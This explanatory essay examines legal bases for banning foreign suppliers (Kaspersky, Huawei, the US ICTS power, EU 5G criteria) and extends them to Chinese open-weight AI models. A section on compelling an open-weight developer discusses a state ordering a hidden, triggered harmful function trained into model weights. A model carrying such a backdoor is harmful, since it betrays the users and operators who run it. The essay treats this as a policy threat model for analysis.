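These premises apply to honest suppliers as much as dishonest ones, so good conduct is no defence. Huawei objected to this reasoning after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, labelled it a threat to national security in November 2019. Song Liuping, Huawei's chief legal officer, said the FCC's chairman had provided no evidence and had only one excuse, "Huawei is a Chinese company" (Huawei, 2019). This describes the argument fairly, though its supporters would call Huawei's nationality a reason rather than an excuse.

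### Russian law and Kaspersky

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned a report on Kaspersky's legal duties from Peter Maggs, an American specialist in Russian law. The report is dated December 2, 2017, less than three months after the department ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. According to the Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), Maggs found that companies such as Kaspersky had to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, and might also have to install equipment supplied by the FSB for accessing information stored on computers.

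Maggs's most far-reaching conclusion was that Kaspersky counted as an "organizer of dissemination of information on the Internet" under a 2006 law on information, according to the Internet Governance Project (2018). The company would then have to store records of communications in Russia, and from July 2018 their content too, and give both to the security services. It would also have to let the FSB monitor data passing between its computers in Russia and its customers. Kaspersky denied that it belonged in this category.

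Kaspersky commissioned its own expert, Kaj Hober of Uppsala University in Sweden, who finished his reply in January 2019. *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* argued that the 2006 law did not apply, because the company does not carry messages between internet users. Hober also found nothing in the law on investigations about installing FSB equipment. But he accepted that under Article 15 of the law on the FSB, private companies "have an obligation to assist the Federal Security Service in its activities, if asked", within the limits set by the law.

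On its website, Kaspersky summarised Hober's findings differently, writing that the FSB may ask the company to cooperate but that the company is not obliged to do so. That fits his reading of Article 13, under which the FSB has a right to receive information but nobody is obliged to provide it. It does not fit his reading of Article 15. In the later proceedings that led to the 2024 ban, Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests, according to the Department of Commerce. This was not quite an admission, and the company concentrated on denying that it could deliberately collect sensitive data about Americans. Still, after 2019 the two sides disagreed mainly about how much the FSB could demand.

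Russian companies have little ability to refuse government demands, regardless of what the law requires. In March 2018 the Russian communications regulator gave the messaging service Telegram 30 days to hand over what the FSB needed to read its users' messages, or be blocked, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Telegram refused, and Russia blocked it for two years. It was able to refuse because its founder and staff had left the country, whereas Kaspersky had its headquarters and thousands of employees there. The Moscow Times (2020) relayed a report by The Bell, a Russian news outlet, that the FSB had ordered internet companies to install equipment giving its officers continuous access. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

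Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the focus on legislation "really misses the point", because no Russian company could conceivably say no to the FSB. *Hacking and Firewalls Under Seige* (2025), a study of Russia's cyber industry by the American research organisation CNA, found that the state can coerce anyone in the industry but also uses contracts and other incentives.

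### China's National Intelligence Law

Critics of Huawei usually cite two articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for necessary help. The Chinese verb in Article 14 can mean "request" or "require", and translators have used both.

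The law also limits intelligence work, which must respect human rights and lawful interests (Article 8). Agencies may not exceed their powers (Article 19), and anyone may report or sue them for doing so (Article 27). Under Article 28, a person who obstructs intelligence work risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner (2017) pointed out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to help. The counter-espionage rules are clearer and harsher. Under them, refusing legally required assistance counts as intent to obstruct, according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*.

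Huawei commissioned a 37-page legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the FCC in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put its main claims to other lawyers for the Financial Times:

| Zhong Lun's claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| No law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor | The duty to cooperate is vague enough to include one; Lester Ross of the law firm WilmerHale called the claim "disingenuous" |
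| Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests | Companies have often had to hand over customers' data; Yahoo's led to ten years in prison for the journalist Shi Tao |
| The law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad | The law covers intelligence work outside China; Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons said the state can punish refusal whatever the law says |
| The authorities may demand help only for clear and specific purposes | Beijing has interpreted national security very broadly |

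Yang found no public example of a company that had refused such a request and stayed in China. A partner at a Chinese firm told her that no procedure existed for fighting one in court. Zhong Lun answered that such cases are rare, so a lack of precedents is normal. The lack of known refusals could mean that companies don't dare to refuse, or that the agencies seldom ask companies like Huawei for anything they would want to refuse.

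Huawei also cited a review by the London law firm Clifford Chance, which called the Zhong Lun opinion sound but said the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies China, added that one of the opinion's two Chinese authors was a Communist Party member whom the Party had honoured as an outstanding lawyer. This gives reason to doubt his independence, though it does not make his reading of the statute wrong. Western scholars of Chinese law disagreed with each other. According to the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019), Donald Clarke found the opinion unconvincing, while Jacques deLisle largely supported Huawei's position.

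Both sides may have paid too much attention to the wording of the law. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says that the law codifies existing practice. Carlsson (2025), in the Swedish policy brief *Kinas underrättelselag*, agrees and traces the duty to power relations in China. The state can put pressure on managers through their careers, families or homes. If that is right, a Chinese company was about as open to pressure in 2016 as in 2018, and a better-drafted law would offer little reassurance. Australia took this into account in its 2018 guidance on 5G, which did not mention any statute. The guidance warned carriers against suppliers "subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts*.

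Carlsson also reads the law as covering foreign companies' operations inside China, though not their parent companies abroad. Many Western technology firms have engineers in China. A buyer who excluded every supplier within reach of Chinese intelligence would have few suppliers left, so in practice the argument depends on how much of a company, and of its leadership, the state can reach.

### Means and motive

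Nearly every antivirus maker and network supplier could harm its customers, so the case for banning one depends largely on motive. Supporters of the bans usually point to the state's general conduct as evidence of motive, such as Russia's interference in the 2016 American election or China's long record of hacking. It is harder to show that the state would use a particular supplier. Kaspersky had more than 400 million customers, according to CTIIC's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), a summary by an American intelligence centre. If customers caught the company spying once, Russia could lose one of its few world-class software exporters and whatever access it provided. That gives Moscow a reason to hold back in peacetime, but a much weaker one in a war, when exports matter less and a single act of sabotage might be very valuable. A clean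 peacetime record is therefore little reassurance to a defence ministry worried mainly about wartime sabotage.

### Kaspersky Lab v. DHS

Kaspersky brought two cases, one against Homeland Security's directive and one against the American ban that became law in December 2017, and lost on appeal on November 30, 2018. It argued that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The American constitution forbids such laws. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment.

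In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel, writing for the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, applied three tests for punishment. The most important is whether the burden is so far out of proportion to the stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretext. The others are whether the burden resembles historical punishments, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

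Kaspersky failed all three. Experts had testified to Congress that Russia could use the software to get into federal computers with or without the company's cooperation. One of them, Sean Kanuck, had explained that Russian surveillance law could turn Kaspersky into a channel without any "willful complicity" on its part. The heads of six intelligence agencies had told a Senate hearing that they would not install the product on their own computers. Removing it was, in Tatel's words, "prophylactic, not punitive". Congress did not have to wait for a threat it had identified to cause provable harm.

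He weighed both the "not insignificant probability" that the software could compromise federal systems and the size of the possible damage. Suppose a government estimates a 1% chance of such an attack each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack in fifteen years is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. That may be too high for a system that holds military secrets when a comparable American product is available. This reasoning doesn't require a finding of guilt, but it does depend on switching being easy. A 14% risk might be worth taking if the alternative were no antivirus at all.

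Kaspersky proposed less restrictive measures, including an expiry date for the ban or permission to sell if the company left Russia. Tatel answered that these would either protect the government less or do little to reduce the burden on the company. Kaspersky also objected that many security companies operate in Russia, but Tatel found that Congress could reasonably think Kaspersky's ties to the country were different "in degree and kind".

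The ruling against Kaspersky is narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges used the testimony only to establish what Congress had heard and did not decide whether it was true. They did not rule on the merits of Homeland Security's directive, because striking it down would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute remained in force. They also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software and left everyone else free to buy it, which made the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". A ban on private use would therefore need a different justification.

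### American law compels American companies too

Defenders of Huawei often reply that Washington can do the same. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, the government has secretly compelled American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo fought an earlier version of this power in a secret court, under threat of fines of $250,000 a day, and lost. The threat became public in 2014. In Britain, a 1984 law similarly let ministers give secret directions to telecom companies until Parliament replaced it in 2016.

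Americans make two replies. The first is that their system has safeguards. Microsoft won an appeal against a US government demand for emails stored in Dublin, although Congress then changed the law. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI dropped its demand after finding another way in. A Chinese company could hardly do either. But the safeguards mostly protect Americans, and Section 702 is aimed at foreigners, so this reply should reassure American customers more than foreign ones.

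The other reply is that the concern was always about which state is an adversary. An American agency does not mind that the FBI can compel Microsoft, because the FBI works for the same government. This is a good answer for the United States and a fairly good one for its close allies. But accepting it means accepting that jurisdiction, compulsion and means are much the same on both sides. The argument then depends on a political judgement about which government wishes the buyer harm, which expertise in Russian or Chinese law cannot settle.

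### A country that trusts neither

Brazil learned from the Snowden documents in 2013 that the NSA had monitored its president's communications. A country in that position can apply the argument to American and Chinese suppliers and reach the same conclusion about each, but excluding both may leave it with nothing to buy.

Choosing a supplier from a neutral country offers less protection than it seems to. For decades Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of the machines, which customers could not have learned by studying Swiss law.

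Buying from suppliers in rival states reduces some risks and increases others. A country that fears being cut off is safer with two such suppliers than one, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut it off together. But if both suppliers have access to the same data, two governments have a chance to read it. A country can also choose products that give the supplier less power. A hosted AI model lets the host's government obtain prompts and cut off access, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models discovered in June 2026. Running downloaded weights on local computers gives the developer's government neither power, so a Brazilian ministry might reasonably prefer self-hosted Chinese weights to a hosted American model, or self-hosted American weights to a hosted Chinese one.

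### Compelling an open-weight developer

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are subject to Chinese law, and their managers are as exposed to pressure as Huawei's, so the first two premises hold. Companies elsewhere that build on Chinese weights may be beyond Beijing's reach, but the people who trained the original weights were not.

Many demands under security laws are for information that a company already holds, but the developer of a self-hosted model does not hold its users' prompts. The state would have to order the developer to build something harmful into the model. So Zhong Lun's claim that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor matters more here than it did for customer data, as does the reply that the duty to cooperate has no clear limits.

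The order would also have to come at the right time. If DeepSeek received one tomorrow, it could alter its hosted service, replace the files on its download page and compromise its next model, but it could not change copies that customers had already downloaded. The state would therefore have to act before a model's release, or wait for the next one and hope that the customers it is targeting adopt it.

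A government that has to act before a model's release must plan far ahead. In theory, Moscow could have waited for a crisis and then had Kaspersky send one bad update to one ministry. A Chinese agency would have to decide during training what it wanted the model to do and what would trigger it, without knowing who would eventually run the file. Security researchers and Chinese companies would receive the same file as everyone else, and every copy would remain as evidence. Much of the case against downloaded weights depends on the technical question of how well a developer could hide such a function.

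The Chinese government already openly shapes models before release. Since August 2023, its rules have required generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. Some effects of that training remain in the published weights, so a downloaded Chinese model may avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. This shows that the state can make developers change how a model behaves everywhere, but it is not evidence of secret orders aimed at foreign users.

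The state would probably find it more practical to compel changes to the next version. Chinese developers release new models several times a year, and customers who want the best performance tend to adopt them quickly, so each release gives the state a new opportunity. A cautious customer can stay on an old version while others examine the new one. The delay matters little for a model that sorts invoices, but it matters more for one that writes software, where a year-old model may be far behind its competitors.

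## The American legal power used to ban Kaspersky in 2024

When Kaspersky lost in court in 2018, the judges stressed that the government had only stopped its own use of the company's software. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. By then the government had gained the power to restrict private purchases as well as its own, and officials have since considered using that power against Chinese AI models.

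### From federal computers to private ones

Homeland Security's directive of September 13, 2017 bound only the civilian agencies of the executive branch. The department oversees the security of those agencies' computers but not of military or intelligence systems, and it could not order private companies to remove anything. Agencies had to find Kaspersky products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them within 90. The directive covered Kaspersky-branded products, but not Kaspersky code inside other companies' products or Kaspersky's training and threat-intelligence services.

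Congress closed most of these gaps that December, in section 1634 of the defence act for 2018. From October 2018 no part of the federal government, including the armed forces, could use any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had provided in whole or in part. Contractors could not supply such products to the government or use them to produce work for it, but they could keep them on computers they did not use for government work.

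Section 889 of the next year's defence act was harder on contractors. It covers Huawei and ZTE and, for some uses, three Chinese makers of radios and cameras. Since August 2019 agencies may not buy anything that depends on these companies' equipment. Since August 2020 they may not sign a contract with a firm that uses such equipment as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. A hotel chain that wants federal bookings therefore has to check its own network. Congress exempted equipment that can neither route users' traffic nor read the data inside it. Huawei sued in Texas, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, as Kaspersky had also argued. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020.

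A company that wanted no federal money could ignore these restrictions. On May 15, 2019, President Trump extended the government's reach to such companies with Executive Order 13873. He issued it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions, which lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The order lets the Commerce Secretary block transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) if a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

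The order applies to every company and person under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's rules for applying it took effect in March 2021 and named six foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. Under these rules, the department can open a case itself or at another agency's request. It must give the supplier its initial conclusions and a chance to respond before it decides whether to allow the transactions, forbid them or allow them with conditions.

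### The Kaspersky case

According to the Department of Commerce, the Justice Department asked it on August 25, 2021 to review Kaspersky's American sales. Commerce checked that its rules covered the sales, accepted the request, and subpoenaed the company on May 25, 2022. Officials met with Kaspersky that July and September. They reviewed documents from the company, public sources, and unclassified material from other agencies, and Commerce did not claim to have used classified intelligence.

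On October 5, 2023, Commerce gave Kaspersky an initial determination that proposed a ban. The company presented its reply in person on December 7, and officials asked for it in writing. Kaspersky sent its arguments and a list of proposed safeguards on January 3, 2024, and answered further questions on January 12. Commerce found that the reply challenged its reasoning but offered no new evidence. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, signed the final determination on June 14, and the government published it on June 24, two years and ten months after the Justice Department's request.

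From July 20, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the banned products. Until September 29, it could still send updates to existing customers and run the Kaspersky Security Network, the service through which users' computers report suspicious files. After that date it had to stop both, and nobody in the United States could resell the software, license it for resale or build it into another product. Violators risk civil penalties, and wilful violators risk criminal ones.

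The ten weeks between the two dates gave customers time to find a replacement. Commerce did not forbid them to keep using the old program, and said when it announced the ban that they would face no penalty for doing so. But antivirus software that receives no updates soon stops recognising new malware. By stopping Kaspersky from supplying updates, Commerce made the software nearly useless without checking anybody's computer.

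### The three findings

The Commerce Department did not dispute that Kaspersky's products caught viruses, but it considered this irrelevant because software can protect each of its customers and still make the country less safe if a hostile state can use it to do harm.

Commerce found that Kaspersky was under Russian jurisdiction, which the company did not deny. A Russian company owned the rights to the software, much of the development took place in Russia, and Eugene Kaspersky, the chief executive and majority owner, lived there. To show that Russia would want to misuse such a company, Commerce cited American charges from 2020 against six Russian military intelligence officers over destructive malware, though those charges did not involve Kaspersky. The company offered two changes to its American operations and staffing, but Commerce refused them because employees in Russia could still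 have reached the same systems over the network.

Commerce's finding on data concerned what the software could collect. The software ran with kernel-level access, and Kaspersky's engineers knew its weak points. They could make daily changes to the patterns it searched for, and Commerce thought they could use those patterns to find sensitive files as well as malware. Officials had alleged in 2017 that this was happening, but Commerce claimed only that it was possible.

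Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only statistics or data that nobody could trace to a person. Commerce answered that the company's leaders could change such internal policies at any time, and that engineers could get around them by designing weaknesses into the source code. It also pointed to the licence terms, which let the software collect device identifiers, registration details, locations and images. One service for finding lost phones could switch on the phone's camera. The terms are evidence against the claim that the data were anonymous, but weaker evidence of espionage, since a tool for finding lost phones needs the phone's location.

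Commerce rejected the technical and operational safeguards that Kaspersky offered on data because none would be completely effective. In particular, they did not adequately address weaknesses that might enter the source code during development abroad. Hardly any security measure is completely effective, so if Commerce applied that standard to every supplier from an adversary state, few could meet it without cutting ties with their home country. However, Commerce also used the milder word "sufficient". The high standard is also easier to defend for a program that can read every file on a computer and has good American competitors.

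The last finding was that Russia, through Kaspersky, could install malware on American computers or withhold updates from chosen customers. For example, a power company that did not receive the description of a new virus would be open to attack by whoever had written it. Kaspersky described its safeguards against malicious code, but Commerce replied that the company could help Russian hackers without inserting any. It could tell them which devices ran which programs, and it often learns of new vulnerabilities before the public does because it scans computers worldwide. Kaspersky's proposed new measures did not prevent this either. Commerce's objection also applied to the company's offer to let outsiders review its code, because they could read all of it and find nothing wrong while the harm came from information Kaspersky passed on or an update it failed to send.

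Commerce answered each of Kaspersky's proposals in an appendix, which is confidential because it contains the company's business information. Kaspersky has read the appendix, but outsiders cannot, so they cannot judge whether Commerce rejected a particular safeguard on its merits or would have refused anything a Russian company proposed. A lawsuit might have settled the question, but Kaspersky began closing its American business in July 2024, and no court ruled on the determination.

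### Resold software and information services

Some companies built Kaspersky's software into their own products or sold it under their own names, a practice known as white-labelling. Commerce banned this too. It reasoned that users who did not know where the code came from might put it on sensitive networks.

An equivalent rule for AI would cover American products built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's programming model, which is based on Kimi. It would be harder to apply because further training can change weights throughout a model, whereas Kaspersky's engine remained a distinct piece of software inside another company's product. Nobody has settled how much change would make a Chinese model American. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the cases of a Chinese model improved by an American startup and a derivative later hosted in Europe.

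The ban did not apply to Kaspersky's threat-intelligence reports, training courses and consulting, as long as they were purely informational or educational. Commerce gave no public reason for the exemption. The obvious one is that a report gives Kaspersky no access to the files on a customer's computer. Another possible reason is that the 1977 act protects information, and that protection matters a good deal for AI models.

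### From one company to a class of product

In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the same power without naming a company. Its rule on connected vehicles covers the parts and software that link passenger cars to outside networks, and the software that drives automated cars. Starting with model year 2027, manufacturers may not sell cars in the United States with such software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban on hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers must declare that they comply with the rule, and can apply for permission to do something it otherwise forbids.

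When Commerce regulates a whole class of products, it does not have to spend three years investigating each supplier. But suppliers lose the individual hearing that Kaspersky had, and Commerce does not have to show anything about a supplier's conduct or its particular ties to the state.

Commerce's vehicle rule exempts open-source software that anyone may freely use and change, unless someone has modified it for private use without sharing the result. Similar wording might not protect Chinese open-weight models, which are seldom fully open source. Still, Commerce decided for vehicles that a Chinese programmer's contribution to a public project did not pose the same problem as a Chinese company's closed product.

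Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, presents the Kaspersky ban and the vehicle rule as two templates for restricting Chinese AI. Commerce could name particular developers, such as Moonshot, because of ties to Chinese security services. Or it could write a rule for a whole class of models, using published test results to decide which models and uses to restrict. Either approach would require more evidence than Commerce needed against Kaspersky, when it had to show only that Russian law applied to the company, not that the company had ties to Russian intelligence. The article favours requiring more evidence partly because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies and would be easier to challenge in court.

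### Whether the power reaches a free download

In everyday speech a transaction involves two parties and usually a payment. Executive Order 13873 defines it much more widely, as any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in or use of the technology. Commerce's rules add continuing activities such as software updates and the hosting of apps for consumers to download. On that wording, renting out Kimi K3 from an American data centre is a transaction. So, most likely, is offering the weights for download on an American website, or simply running them at home. The other conditions are mostly easy to meet as well:

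| Condition | Kaspersky's antivirus | A Chinese model downloaded in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody under American jurisdiction takes part | A Massachusetts subsidiary sold it | The user, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
| An adversary has jurisdiction over the supplier | Russia | China |
| Commerce's rules list the type of technology | Yes, for its use of personal data and its role in critical infrastructure | Yes, the 2021 rules list artificial intelligence |
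| A foreigner has an interest in the property | A Russian company owned the rights | Clear under a commercial licence, arguable under a free one |

The last condition could be disputed for some models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models, and have revenue above $20 million a year, to sign a separate agreement with it, according to Just Security. An American cloud company that signs one has an ordinary commercial relationship with a Chinese supplier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the far looser MIT licence, as the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes. That licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. American courts have not settled whether weights qualify for copyright, since a computer calculates them. If they do not, an American who runs a free copy could argue that no Chinese company has any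 interest left in it. The government would answer that courts have read "interest" very broadly in sanctions cases, and its argument would probably be stronger.

The stronger objection comes from the 1977 act. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using it to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", and in 1994 it extended the protection to any format or medium. The statute's examples include films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. Congress did not want sanctions to cut Americans off from foreign books and ideas.

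Defenders of open models can argue that a weights file is information, since it is a list of numbers that its developer has published, and that American appeals courts have treated source code as speech. The government can answer that a model is a working tool, closer to an antivirus program than to a film. Commerce banned Kaspersky's software under the same act, which suggests that it does not regard software in general as informational material. The Treasury's sanctions rules also exclude most exports of controlled software from the exemption.

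Those Treasury rules also limit the exemption to material that is fully created and already exists at the time of the transaction. They don't govern Commerce's cases, but they give some idea of how the government reads the statute. A published weights file meets the condition. A hosted model writes each answer on request, so it looks more like a service made to order. The downloaded model therefore has a better claim to protection, even though the hosted one generally leaves its user more exposed to the supplier.

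In 2020 President Trump tried to ban the Chinese video app TikTok under the same act, and Commerce ordered app stores to stop offering it. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia applied the exemption and blocked the ban. They reasoned that users exchange videos through TikTok, so banning it would indirectly restrict informational materials. The rulings would only partly help Chinese developers, because with a self-hosted model only the weights file crosses the border, and no court has decided whether such a file is informational material.

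Congress can avoid the problem by passing a separate law, because the exemption limits only what presidents do under the 1977 act. Congress passed such a law for TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. That same month, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, but it did not pass. Such a law would still have to survive a free-speech challenge.

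Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce against people who have already downloaded a model's weights. The Commerce Department could keep American cloud companies from offering the model and American websites from hosting the weights, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Hobbyists and small companies would probably go on using the models. The ban would work mainly on large firms with lawyers and auditors, which might be enough if the main worry is code for banks, hospitals or defence suppliers.

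### Draft rules and warnings since 2025

Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models inside the administration in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The drafts used the department's authority over domestic supply chains, which probably means the ICTS power, though Axios did not say so. Officials considered three other measures that year:

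- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence
- an advisory from the NSA and the White House cyber office about Chinese AI developers
- an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach

The proposed order might have worked as a ban on hosting, because nobody can fully review what a set of weights will do and a careful company could hardly give the required guarantee. An Entity List entry would probably have done less than Axios suggested when it wrote that listing would in effect cut off American access, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Commerce put Zhipu, the developer of GLM, on the list in January 2025, but the American programming tools Cursor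 and Windsurf have still offered its models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four ideas. This account comes from unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce answered Axios' questions. One source also said that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions, had left. Senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, new Commerce rules and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays a New York Times report. OpenAI and Anthropic,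 which sell closed models, pressed for restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. The administration set the harsher options aside and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

The White House then defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, that is, training its own model on that model's outputs, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That accusation supports sanctions or export controls better than an ICTS ban, because the ICTS test is whether a product endangers its users, and a stolen model can still be safe to run.

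In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) still described the Entity List and supply-chain restrictions as tools that officials could choose. The October orders against DeepSeek are based on procurement law and do not restrict private users. On November 16, Commerce issued a rule that requires licences when data centres abroad provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule makes Chinese models harder to train but does not restrict Americans who use them. Commerce had apparently issued no ICTS rule on AI models by early December 2026.

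The government may not need a formal ban to discourage the use of Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, described how officials could do so with vague guidance that spreads "FUD", or fear, uncertainty and doubt. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He warned against also frightening the big cloud companies, because startups would then move to less reputable hosts.

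Ball's remarks are often read as an argument that vague warnings would amount to a ban. He did explain how that could happen, but it is less clear whether he objected to the idea. The Decoder called his comment a prediction, while The Stack, a technology publication, took the proposal for "soft law that creates FUD" as advice from an OpenAI executive whose company would gain from it. His reference to "a happy middle ground" suggests he saw some merit in the approach. One of Axios' sources likewise described procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

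A warning would give a Chinese developer much less protection than Kaspersky had. To ban Kaspersky, Commerce had to state its reasons, consider the company's reply and sign a decision that a court could review. An agency generally doesn't have to do any of this to publish an advisory, and a developer would struggle to challenge a document that forbids nothing. A warning would probably also avoid the dispute over informational materials. Its supporters can fairly say that it leaves each company free to judge its own risk, and that officials can withdraw it more easily than a ban. A games studio would have that freedom in practice, but a bank would have less once its regulator had read the advisory.

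## European rules that judge the supplier as well as the product

The American power used against Kaspersky depends on a list of foreign adversaries. European governments have mostly avoided such lists and instead written general criteria for judging any supplier. A company can fail these criteria even if its product passes every test.

Suppose a Swedish manufacturer sells the same base station as a manufacturer from a state that regularly hacks European ministries and has no independent courts. An engineer who takes both apart will find no difference. But the phone company will need patches and repairs from the maker for ten years or more, and in that time the second maker is more likely to receive a government order it cannot refuse. European officials call this a non-technical vulnerability, and they call a supplier that is badly exposed to it a high-risk supplier.

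### The 5G criteria

In October 2019 the EU's member states published a joint assessment of the risks in 5G networks. They agreed to judge suppliers on:

- how likely a government outside the EU is to interfere with the company
- whether the company can keep delivering
- the quality of its products and security practices, including its control over its own suppliers

A laboratory can help only with the last of these. The member states named several warning signs of interference. The company may have close ties to its government, or an ownership structure that gives the state influence over it. Its home country may lack democratic or legal checks, or have no security or data-protection agreement with the EU. The state may also be able to pressure the company in other ways, for instance because the factory is on its territory.

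The assessment led to the EU's 5G Toolbox, which the NIS Cooperation Group published in January 2020 as *Cybersecurity of 5G networks*. The group brings together national cybersecurity authorities, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The toolbox has eight strategic and eleven technical measures. Under strategic measure SM03, each country should set clear criteria based on the 2019 factors, add information from its own security services, and assess every relevant supplier. It should then restrict high-risk suppliers in the sensitive parts of the network, and exclude them where nothing less would work. Phone companies should manage the remaining risk, for example by auditing their supply chains.

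The group concluded that technical measures alone could not deal with interference by a foreign state. Strict access controls limit what a supplier's engineers can do, but a government can still order them to attempt interference. The group also classed both the radio access network and the core as sensitive, while Britain was still treating the two differently that month.

The Toolbox is not a law, and it names no company. Each state chooses its own measures based on its existing networks and how much they depend on a given supplier, and can allow a transition period. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 member states had adopted or were preparing laws that let them assess and restrict suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted report on Member States' progress in implementing the EU Toolbox*.

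The European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023), published that month, called the national decisions against Huawei and ZTE justified and concluded that the two companies posed "materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers". The Commission urged the remaining states to act quickly because European networks are connected to each other. It also promised that, for its own offices, it would stop buying connections that relied on the two companies' equipment.

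The Commission's seven grounds included the assessments and laws of member states and other countries, a report by the EU's auditors, the likelihood of interference by a government without adequate legal constraints, hacking attempts against EU institutions, and the two companies' large share of European networks. None of these is a finding about the equipment itself. Relying on member states' assessments is also partly circular, since the Commission cited some governments' decisions when it urged others to decide the same way. The agreement of ten governments is weaker evidence than ten independent decisions would be, because all of them had heard the same American warnings and some had decided confidentially.

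### German law on critical components

Germany turned the criteria into binding rules in May 2021, when it added section 9b to the law that governs the BSI, its federal cybersecurity agency. The section applied to critical components, meaning products that a law had designated as critical and whose failure could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. In practice, only telecommunications had a list of such components.

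An operator had to notify the Interior Ministry before first using a new type of critical component. It then had to wait two months, or up to four in difficult cases, while the ministry decided whether to forbid the use. The operator also had to submit a declaration of trustworthiness in which the manufacturer vouched for its whole supply chain and explained how it ensured that the component had no features suited to sabotage, espionage or terrorism.

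A dishonest manufacturer would sign such a declaration as readily as an honest one, but a false statement or a broken promise then gave the ministry grounds to act. The ministry could also find a manufacturer untrustworthy if it hindered security tests, failed to report and fix flaws promptly, or had supplied a component with a hidden harmful function. In serious cases it could ban all of the manufacturer's critical components.

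The ministry could forbid a component even if the manufacturer had kept every promise. It could consider whether a foreign government controlled the company, whether the company had taken part in activities that harmed the security of Germany or its allies, and whether using the component fitted the security policy of Germany, the EU or NATO. The last is a question of foreign policy, and no manufacturer can change the answer.

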